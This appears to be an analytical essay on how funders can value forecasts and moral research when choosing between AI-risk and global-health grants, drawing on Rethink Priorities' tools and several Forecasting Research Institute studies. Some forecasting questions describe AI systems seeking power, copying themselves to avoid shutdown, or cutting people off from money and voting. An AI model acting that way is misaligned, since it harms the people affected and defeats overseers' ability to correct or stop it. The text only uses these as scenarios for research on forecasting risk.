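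In the running example, we fix A's yield at 3 units if risk is high and 0.5 if it is low, whichever moral view is right. B is worth 0.5 units if future people count for a lot (w = 2) and 3.33 if they count for little (w = 0.3), which averages to about 1.92. At a prior of 0.2, the funder now chooses B, and would still do so after a forecast of high risk, when A yields 1.42.

| | B's value held fixed | A's value held fixed |
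|---|---|---|
| Choice with a prior of 0.2 | A | B |
| A 70% forecast adds, prior 0.2 | 0.091 | 0 |
| A 70% forecast adds, prior 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

The two columns use different units, so 0.091 and 0.17 can't be compared. The zeros are the important entries. The funder's moral views and beliefs about AI are the same in both columns, but the choice of unit reverses both the choice of grant and who should buy the forecast.

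One argument for holding B fixed is that a funder is usually surer of the value of saving a child's life today than of the value of making a distant generation possible, and it seems natural to measure the less certain value in terms of the more certain one. The same reasoning would measure a hen's pain in units of human pain. But this works only if the moral views agree on what saving a child is worth, and some pairs of theories may share no value that could serve as a unit. For example, halving everyone's wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism but required under total utilitarianism, because total wellbeing would double. It is unclear how to tell whether making this change is a greater wrong under the first theory than refusing it is under the second.

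In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore argue that the right method depends on what information the theories provide. Some theories only rank the options, while others also include how much better one option is than another. Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires the sizes of these differences, and they must be comparable between theories. A worldview split doesn't need that comparison, and neither does the bargain above, since each side measures its gain in its own units.

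### What moral information is worth

A funder that is unsure about w could pay for philosophy instead of forecasts. MacAskill and colleagues use their account to examine the value of moral enquiry, and the funder can calculate that value the same way it calculates the value of a forecast.

Suppose again that the funder maximises expected choiceworthiness, with B's value fixed, a prior of 0.2 and equal credence in the two weights. It would choose A and expect 2 per dollar if it learned that w was 2, or choose B and get 1 if it learned that w was 0.3. The average is 1.5, compared with 1.15 now, so perfect moral information is worth 0.35 per dollar. Perfect information about AI risk is worth 0.34, and the 70% forecast is worth 0.091.

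The value of learning w and the value of the forecast can't be added together. Once the funder knows w, no forecast of AI risk would change which grant it makes, so the forecast is worth nothing to it. A funder that is close to deciding how much weight to give future people should probably do so before commissioning a study of AI risk.

No one can obtain perfect moral information, so the 0.35 is an upper bound. Researchers can study how many neurons a shrimp has or what people believe on reflection, but no future event will settle whether a total utilitarian was right. A funder also can't check a philosopher's track record as it can a forecaster's. We therefore know much less about how close real moral research comes to its upper bound than we do for forecasting.

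### How Rethink Priorities' tools handle these choices

Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users choose which moral views are represented, how many delegates each view gets, and how the delegates reach a decision. One of its 19 hypothetical projects, the "Cassandra Fund", would raise public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Users can change the project's scale, meaning how much good it would do if it succeeded and every benefit counted fully.

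When Rethink Priorities multiplied the Cassandra Fund's scale by ten, the project became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and a form of bargaining, but not under approval voting, which favours projects that are acceptable on many moral views. The change made no difference on a view that counts only people alive now, because all the extra good went to people in the future. So if two funders give the same credence to each moral view but combine the views differently, a better estimate of a project's scale can change one funder's grant and not the other's.

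The team also filled the parliament roughly according to a 2019 survey of effective altruists, in which about two thirds identified most with utilitarianism. Following only the most popular view favoured work on catastrophic risks. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp, while approval voting and the bargaining methods spread the money over several causes. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* concludes that the evidence for using any particular method is weak.

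In May 2026, Rethink Priorities applied these ideas to real donations by launching the Cross-Cause Fund, along with the Donor Compass, a quiz that turns a donor's views into a suggested allocation. The fund's model scores several existing charitable funds under 14 worldviews and allocates money in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as that fund receives more. At launch, the model combined nine methods for settling disagreements between the worldviews. It now uses six, each with its own credence, according to *Methodology*. The Cross-Cause Fund had allocated more than $700,000 by its first distribution round, described in *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

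Averaging the methods keeps any one of them from dominating the result, but the credences in the methods are matters of judgement, and partly one person's judgement. Marcus A. Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, wrote that some inputs, such as the choice of methods, were his. A commenter worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on the question, and that Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions for this reason.

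The model separates two kinds of doubt about animals: the probability that an animal's welfare matters at all, and how much it matters if it does. Rethink Priorities explains that helping a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain is a gamble, while helping one that certainly suffers half as much as a human is not. A funder that only maximises expected value can multiply the two numbers, but one that dislikes the risk of achieving nothing will treat the cases differently.

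Attitudes to risk can matter more than moral weights. One Donor Compass setting gives full weight to the lower 97.5% of a fund's simulated results and rapidly reduces the weight on the rest, to zero by the 99.9th percentile. In the walkthrough, this barely changed the score for global health, from 20,024 to 19,796. It turned the scores for the biosecurity, nuclear and AI funds negative, because almost all of their expected value came from a few extremely good outcomes. A forecast that doubled the probability of a catastrophe would not lead a donor using this setting to fund prevention if the donor still thought the grant did harm on balance.

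The Cross-Cause Fund's sensitivity to its inputs also indicates which forecasts might be useful to it. The model reduces the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI work by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI undoes the benefits. Davis chose that figure by informally asking several people and using his own judgement, and he would like to improve it with formal surveys or a panel of experts. A forecasting organisation could easily provide either. But he found that raising the discount to 90% moves little extra money to AI, so a more accurate figure would be worth little to the fund.

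Forecasts of how extinction risk divides among AI, pandemics and nuclear war look more useful, because small changes in those shares can redirect a significant part of the money. But the model cannot yet evaluate the forecasters, because Rethink Priorities has not included work that aims to improve giving decisions. Rethink Priorities told a commenter that the model doesn't cover research to reduce moral uncertainty either, but that future versions might.

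### Disagreements no forecast can settle

Forecasters can estimate how likely people are to die in a pandemic by 2050, but forecasts can't settle how bad it would be if the victims' great-grandchildren never existed. They also can't settle how much a shrimp's pain counts, whether a donor should accept a large chance of achieving nothing, or how to reconcile conflicting moral views. Forecasters could predict what most philosophers will believe about these questions in 2050, and those predictions could be checked, but a funder would still have to decide whether to agree with the philosophers.

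Other disagreements are factual but can't be settled in practice, such as whether extinction risk will fall after this century and whether people will have good lives in a million years. Both affect w enormously. Five of the Cross-Cause Fund's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence between them, avoid these questions by giving no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Rethink Priorities defends including the far future in the other nine on the grounds that researchers at least have established ways to model it and broadly agree that human extinction would be bad. It also concedes that the present danger may not pass, although its model largely assumes that it will.

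A funder can still check with little work whether these questions affect its decision to buy a forecast. It can recalculate the forecast's value at the lowest and highest w it takes seriously, and again with a different way of combining those values of w. If the forecast is worth its price in only one of these calculations, the decision depends mainly on a moral judgement, which more accurate forecasters would not make any easier.

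## Finding the questions whose answers would change a grant

People who argue about AI risk often look for a crux, a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. A funder should look for decision cruxes, the questions whose answers would change where its money goes. Many belief cruxes, whose answers would change what the funder thinks, are not decision cruxes. A funder that can't tell them apart may pay for interesting forecasts that make no difference to its grants.

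### From a decision to a list of questions

The funder first names the decision, the amount and the date. For example, it might have to decide in 2028 whether to renew $5 million of AI grants (grant A in the running example) or move the money to global health (grant B). It then finds the break-even probability, which is 0.2 in that example. Next it lists indicators, which are events that could happen before the decision and would be evidence about AI risk.

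For each indicator, the funder needs the probability of the event, the probability of high risk if the event happens, and the probability of high risk if it doesn't. These three numbers must be consistent with the funder's current probability of high risk.

*Present probability = chance of the event × risk if it happens + chance of no event × risk if it doesn't*

The funder can therefore ask forecasters for two of the numbers and calculate the third. The funder can also use the rule to catch mistakes. Someone who puts a risk at 1% and an event's chance at 20% can't also think that the event would raise the risk to 10%, because a 20% chance of a 10% risk implies a present risk of at least 2%.

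Suppose the funder's prior is 0.5, so that it would renew the AI grants. Here are three indicators, with invented numbers.

| Indicator, by the end of 2027 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Does the grant change? | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model shows several dangerous abilities in an independent test | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| An AI accident kills at least 1,000 people | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | No | 0 |
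| The leading AI countries sign a treaty limiting AI training, with inspections | 10% | 0.10 | 0.54 | Yes, if it happens | 0.025 |

Only the treaty is a decision crux. If the countries signed it, grant A would yield 0.75 per dollar and grant B would yield 1, so the funder would gain 0.25 per dollar by switching from A to B. There is a 10% chance that it will need to switch. The accident would be much more shocking, but the funder would just renew grants it was going to renew anyway.

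The remaining steps are to rank the indicators by value and drop those that can't change the funder's choice. It takes less work to drop most of them early, using rough guesses, and save careful forecasting for indicators that might bring the probability close to 0.2. Before discarding the rest, the funder should check whether any two of them together would move the probability past 0.2.

A funder that already pays for AI work should therefore look mainly for events that would reassure it, while one that pays for global health should look for events that would alarm it. If an alarming event doesn't happen, that is also reassuring, but usually only slightly unless the funder had thought the event likely.

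### How the Forecasting Research Institute scores a question

FRI uses "value of information" in a different sense from the formula for grants. It means how much the answer to one question is expected to change a person's belief about an "ultimate question", such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a person's probability moves from p to q, the divergence is:

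*q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))*

A question's score is the average of the divergence if the event happens and the divergence if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each. A question about a startling event therefore tends to get a low score if the event almost certainly won't happen.

People who are already nearly certain can't expect to learn much, so raw scores for a sceptic and a worried person aren't comparable. FRI therefore divides each score by the highest possible score for that person, which a question would get if its answer also revealed the answer to the ultimate question. For someone whose current probability is p, this maximum is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). The result is the percentage of the person's uncertainty that the question would remove on average.

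The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%. This person thinks a certain event is 20% likely. Their probability of catastrophe will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't.

1. The divergence is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't.
2. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029.
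3. The maximum for someone at 25% is 0.562, so the question scores about 5.2%.

To calculate what the same question is worth to a funder, let "high risk" in the running example mean a world in which AI would cause such a catastrophe. At a 25% probability of high risk, grant A yields 1.125 per dollar and the funder chooses it. If the event happens, the probability falls to 6.2%, A's yield falls to 0.655, and the funder gains 0.345 by switching to B. The event has a 20% chance of happening, so the question is worth 0.069 per dollar. Perfect information would be worth 0.375, so the question provides 18% of that value, although it removes only 5.2% of the uncertainty. The question would be worth nothing to a funder whose break-even probability was 5%, because that funder would still choose A at 6.2%.

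The funder doesn't have to wait for the event to happen. If the two conditional forecasts stay the same, the funder's probability of catastrophe falls below 0.2 once the chance of the event rises above about 41%. The funder could ask a forecasting organisation to track that chance and report back if it passes 41%. This would be much more useful to the funder than a quarterly report on AI risk in general.

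### Large changes in belief that leave the grant alone

In the running example, the grant stays the same even if the probability of high AI risk falls from 0.5 to 0.3. FRI's measure can't reflect this because it doesn't account for the break-even probability.

On FRI's measure, the 70% accurate forecast scores 11.9% of the maximum at a prior of 0.5, where it is worthless, and only 10.6% at a prior of 0.2, where it is valuable. The mismatch between score and value is worse for the three indicators in the table. The test of dangerous abilities scores 11.9%, the accident 7.8% and the treaty 5.8%, although the treaty is the only decision crux.

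The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) measure is a sensible first filter. A list of belief cruxes can serve many readers whose grants FRI knows nothing about, and a question that changes no belief can't change a decision. But a funder should also rank the questions again using its own break-even probability. FRI's *adversarial-collab*, a public repository of code and data from one of its projects, includes each participant's conditional forecasts, so a funder could do this using forecasts from the participants whose views are closest to its own.

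### The conditional-trees study

FRI has tested whether a deliberate search produces better questions than the ones people already forecast. It used conditional trees, which are diagrams of events that might lead to a distant outcome, with the probability of the outcome on each path. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that would change that probability and that the person thought were at least 10% likely. The usual dates for these events were 2030, 2050 and 2070, although people who expected rapid AI progress could choose earlier ones.

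FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, while FRI's staff and collaborators did a parallel round, standing in for the experts. These two quick rounds reduced the list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They gave careful forecasts on 13 of the interview questions and on ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. In a separate group, 11 experts each judged a few questions from a similar list.

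The interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, by the superforecasters' scores (p = .025). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. These are some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum.

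| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, housing or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
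| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Investment in AI is high and signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (pursuing the goals people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes a well-known Turing test bet (platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A machine matches graduate students in a broad exam (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

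The comparison was a little unfair to the platforms, because FRI chose the platform questions for popularity, whereas most of the interview questions had passed a screening for informativeness. But the quick scores for the 2030 questions barely correlated with the careful ones (0.03), so the screening can't explain much of the difference. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that platforms don't try to find informative questions; people forecast an election, for example, because they care who wins.

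The ranking within the list is harder to believe. The question about AI systems cutting people off got most of its 3.55% from one forecaster, who thought the event 0.5% likely but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Two months earlier, the same forecaster's quick answers to the same question had scored 1.8%. The top question also ranks first because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. If so, a funder who doesn't belong to that faction should ignore the score.

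Other results also suggest that the scores contain a lot of noise. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two questions in the main survey differed significantly in score. The question about deep-learning revenue scored zero on every superforecaster's quick answers, but later ranked second among the questions for 2030. The experts' second-highest-scoring question for 2030 was about AI systems making purchases, and FRI had picked it at random from the bottom half of the quick round. Some of the best questions may well be among the 62 that nobody examined carefully.

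The headline ratio also reflects one group's view. All eight superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction by 2100. On average they put the probability at 0.25%, while the experts put it at 16.8%. The experts gave the platform question about a broad exam their third-highest score. The two groups can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If nobody has built a capable, aligned AI by 2070, the experts would on average be more worried about extinction and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters would take it as a sign that nobody had built an AI that capable, aligned or not.

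The experts found the questions for 2040–2070 much more informative than those for 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63% respectively (p = .043). A funder who shares the experts' worries may also share their belief that AI will arrive soon. If so, the most informative questions will resolve too late to guide any grants.

A combination of events can be much more informative than any of them alone. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of outcomes for four high-scoring questions (the first, second, fourth and fifth in the table). Their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times its present level if all four events happened and 0.3 times that level if none did. A combination may therefore reach a threshold that no single question reaches. Between the main survey and this one, two of the seven raised their overall probability of extinction, one of them from 1%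 to 4.2%. Either the exercise or the news may have prompted these changes.

### What a search like this costs

The study needed three interviewers and eight question writers, as well as the interviewees and forecasters. Answering all 75 questions carefully would have taken each forecaster about 25 hours. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to judge questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full procedure only for especially valuable topics with plenty of money for research. For other uses, they suggest taking one or two questions from each interview and trying language models or paid crowds for some of the work.

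A funder can run a smaller version of FRI's interviews, and the resulting questions may suit it better. FRI's interviewers usually asked for signs that AI risk was rising, and switched to reassuring signs mainly when someone's estimate was already very high. A funder with a prior of 0.5 and a break-even probability of 0.2 should ask mainly for reassuring signs. It should also ask during the interview how likely each event is, which FRI later regretted not doing. The interviewers found that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier, duller ones. An improbable event can still be a decision crux, as the treaty is, but the funder can't tell whether it is one without knowing its probability.

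Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many of FRI's forecasters at first gave answers that broke the consistency rule, and there is little evidence about how accurate such forecasts are even when they follow it. A funder should be wary of switching a large grant because a conditional forecast of the risk is 0.19 rather than 0.21.

### The adversarial collaboration

A funder that doesn't know which camp to trust may want questions whose answers would bring the camps closer together. FRI looked for these in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 22 participants, described in the section on risks, argued for two months and converged very little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the project worked.

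The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. From April to May 2023, they read each other's arguments, debated on a private forum and held about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and about four received an hour's work each.

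The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Limited changes in belief seem to be common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

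To find questions that might do better, FRI uses a measure called the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce two people's disagreement.

*Value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known*

It measures disagreement by the same kind of divergence as before, taken in both directions because nobody knows which person is right. It weights the two possible answers using a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event (the geometric mean of their odds). A negative result means they should expect to end up further apart. As with the other score, FRI also gives this one as a percentage of the maximum, which here is their entire current disagreement.

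The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar testing group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be relieved if years of progress went by without one. For the median pair of participants, FRI expects the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, about 5%.

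A larger effect was never very likely. If two people agree on how probable an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happens to bring their views closer. Each person's possible future beliefs must average out to their current belief, so the gap between the two people must on average be at least as wide as it is today. A shared crux therefore has to be something whose probability they dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in FRI's earlier tournament, the camps often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction.

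An invented case shows what a strong shared crux would look like. A worried person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a demonstration of dangerous abilities at 80%. Their risk estimate would be 30% after a demonstration and 5% without one. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of a demonstration at 20%. Their risk estimate would be 3% after a demonstration and 0.5% without one. The gap between their risk estimates is 24 points, and it would grow to 27 with a demonstration or shrink to 4.5 without one. Using a compromise probability of 50% for the demonstration, the expected gap is about 16 points, so the answer would remove about a third of the disagreement on average.

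Such a question can be worth more to an undecided funder than to a committed one. A funder that trusts these two people equally puts the risk at 13% and, given the running example's two grants, chooses global health. If the demonstration happens, the worried person will have been right about something the sceptic thought unlikely, and the funder should give the worried person's view four times as much weight as the sceptic's. Its estimate of the risk then rises to about 25% and it switches to AI, so the question is worth about 0.06 per dollar. A funder that simply agrees with the sceptic would never switch, so the question is worth nothing to it. This calculation assumes that being right about the demonstration is a reason to trust someone's view of catastrophe by 2100. FRI leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should count towards that trust.

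FRI found that two often-discussed topics, the economic effects of AI in the next few years and progress in many AI abilities, were weak cruxes. The concerned group learned most from questions about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power and do harm. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is little help to a funder, which would still need to know what had persuaded the peers.

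The groups were closer about the very long run. The sceptics' median probability for a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The median year in which the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, and questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle whether this will happen in 2045 or 2450.

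Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant to FRI for a project of this kind. If the project found a funder one question as good as the published 25% case, worth 0.069 per dollar, the funder would need about $2.4 million that it could move between the two grants to recover the cost of the search. That money would also have to be unspent when the funder learned the answer or saw a clear change in its probability.

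Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, so the answers may take some time. Only five of the 75 questions from the interviews have nominal dates of 2026 or 2027, and some of those are also worded to run to 2030. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" as soon as it happens, but it can't resolve as "no" until the deadline. A funder may therefore get alarming answers early but has to wait until 2030 for reassuring ones. FRI also can't properly check until 2030 or later whether people change their beliefs as much as they predicted, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing by surveying the same people again.

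### When a simpler check is enough

Before paying for any of this, a funder can do a sensitivity analysis. The funder changes each input to its calculation in turn, holding the others fixed, until the ranking of the grants flips, then asks whether that input could plausibly be that far off. For example, a funder with a prior of 0.5 expects 1.75 per dollar from grant A and 1 from grant B. The ranges below are invented.

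| Input | Present value | Ranking flips at | Range the funder takes seriously | Can it flip the ranking alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of high AI risk | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | No |
| A's yield if risk is high | 3 | 1.5 | 1 to 6 | Yes |
| A's yield if risk is low | 0.5 | −1 | 0 to 1 | No |
| B's yield | 1 | 1.75 | 0.8 to 1.5 | No |

This check takes an afternoon and needs no conditional forecasts. It shows that the funder should find out how much good its AI grantees would do in a dangerous world before it pays anyone to forecast how dangerous the world is. Rethink Priorities did a check of this kind when it tested its Cross-Cause Fund's discount for AI's effects.

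However, changing one input at a time can miss combinations. A would still yield 1.25 if only the probability of high risk fell from 0.5 to 0.3, or if only its yield under high risk fell to 2. If both happened, A would yield 0.95 and the ranking would flip. A stricter test is to set every input at once to the end of its range that is worst for the preferred grant. If that grant still comes first, no forecast of those inputs can change the choice as long as the true values lie within the ranges, and the funder can stop looking for cruxes.

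If the grant fails the stricter test, as A does here, the funder knows that its decision could change, but not how likely that is or how much it would gain by switching. An input with a 2% chance of crossing its threshold looks the same in the table as one with a 40% chance. Sensitivity analysis also doesn't identify an event that would show the input had changed, or the date by which the funder would know. It is probably still enough for a $50,000 grant, but for $5 million that the funder could move in either direction, it is worth interviewing a few people, asking them for conditional forecasts, and calculating the value of the two or three indicators that could take the funder across its break-even point.

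## Judging how accurate the forecasts are

Some forecasting errors do a funder no harm because they don't change which grant it chooses. Suppose the funder in the running example, whose break-even probability is 0.2, adopts whatever probability its forecasters give. If they put the chance of high AI risk at 90% when the evidence supports only 60%, the funder chooses grant A, the AI work, which is the right choice at either figure. If they say 25% when the evidence supports 15%, the funder still chooses A, but its expected value is 0.875 per dollar, compared with 1 for global health. The funder loses 0.125 per dollar from this smaller error because the two probabilities are on opposite sides of the break-even point.

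A funder therefore wants to know how often a forecaster would have put it on the wrong side of that point. The usual accuracy measures don't show this directly, though they are a reasonable place to start.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration isn't enough on its own, because someone who gives the average rate for every question can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events are more likely. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

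*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In an invented example, a funder faces ten choices like the one between grants A and B, and the risk turns out to be high in two of them. Four of the ten, including those two, look suspicious beforehand. Three forecasters treat the cases differently.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the four suspicious cases | Forecast for the other six | Calibrated? | Brier score | Value per dollar |
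|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 0% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Clara | 90% | 10% | No | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Clara has the worst score, but the funder makes the same choices with her forecasts as with Ben's. It picks A in the four suspicious cases, where A averages 1.75, and B in the rest. Anna's forecasts never favour either grant. Clara's overconfidence would harm a funder who gives future people half the weight, because that funder's break-even probability is 0.6. It would wrongly choose A in the suspicious cases and lose 0.05 per dollar over the ten cases. So a funder should ask for the individual forecasts and their outcomes, and check which grants it would have chosen.

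Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires many questions. Even by a lenient statistical standard, it takes about 60 independent questions to tell whether events the forecaster calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time rather than 10%.

### The 2025 check of the tournament

The most relevant track record is that of the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2022 tournament, who also estimated existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. FRI found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the third percentile of participants.

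Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both rules are free to use, so a funder should ask any forecasting organisation to publish its scores alongside those of the rules. But neither rule can predict a break in a trend, and such a prediction may be what would change a funder's decision about a grant.

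The forecasters did badly on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
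| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

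The four AI results clearly aren't independent, because one surprise, that language models improved quickly, lies behind all of them. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. A funder that had trusted both groups equally would then give the experts 72% of its trust. If it applied those weights to the tournament's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 (3% from the AI experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters), its own estimate would rise from 1.7% to 2.3%.

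Participants' short-run accuracy had no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100. An excellent record on three-year questions does not justify the same trust in a forecasting organisation's figures for 2100. But FRI had only 38 questions, so it could have missed a weak relationship. The next large batch resolves in 2030 and includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

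### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys of AI experts are one-time polls of different groups of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or just continuing to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, as people in the field have long tended to do.

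FRI designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to get round this by returning to the same people. LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, FRI collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The eighth wave, in 2026, was the first to repeat a question from wave one, so FRI could begin to see who had changed their minds.

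The panel's track record is still very short. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

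A commenter on FRI's post thought the jump was smaller than it looked. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one of the test's 15 problems, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. This is a fair warning against reading too much into one small test, but the experts were forecasting the best single system's score, and their forecasts were far too low.

We found no scored report on the panel's accuracy, and no resolved question on which the median expert was right or too high. One conspicuous miss isn't enough to judge the panel. Several other questions from the same wave cover outcomes at the end of 2026, including data-centre capacity, the share of junior hires at large technology companies and the value of AI companies per employee. Those outcomes should be more useful to a funder than another benchmark, because they bear on how AI affects the economy.

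Forecasters outside the panel have made similar mistakes. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The blog counts this as another failure. Some of the experts it consulted think all such misses since 2022 are one correlated error, after which forecasts may improve again. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting a little works badly for forecasting AI.

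A funder should use the panel's dates as they stand on the correlated-error view, but move them earlier if the method itself is at fault. Before deciding which view is right, the funder can check whether the difference would change its decision. In the choice between slow and fast grants, the slow grant is better if the chance that AGI takes longer than ten years is above one third. The panel's medians imply a chance of about 80%, so a funder that relied only on the panel would switch to the fast grant only after a very large correction.

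### ForecastBench and the AI forecasters

Testing an AI system on past events is risky because the answers may be in its training data or turn up in its searches. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that an AI system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, but the questions had already resolved. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, the AIA team found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. The team also tested the system on 64 live market questions, but acknowledged that these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

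FRI's ForecastBench avoids most of this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Its "dataset" questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the scores allow for the difficulty of the questions and run from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess.

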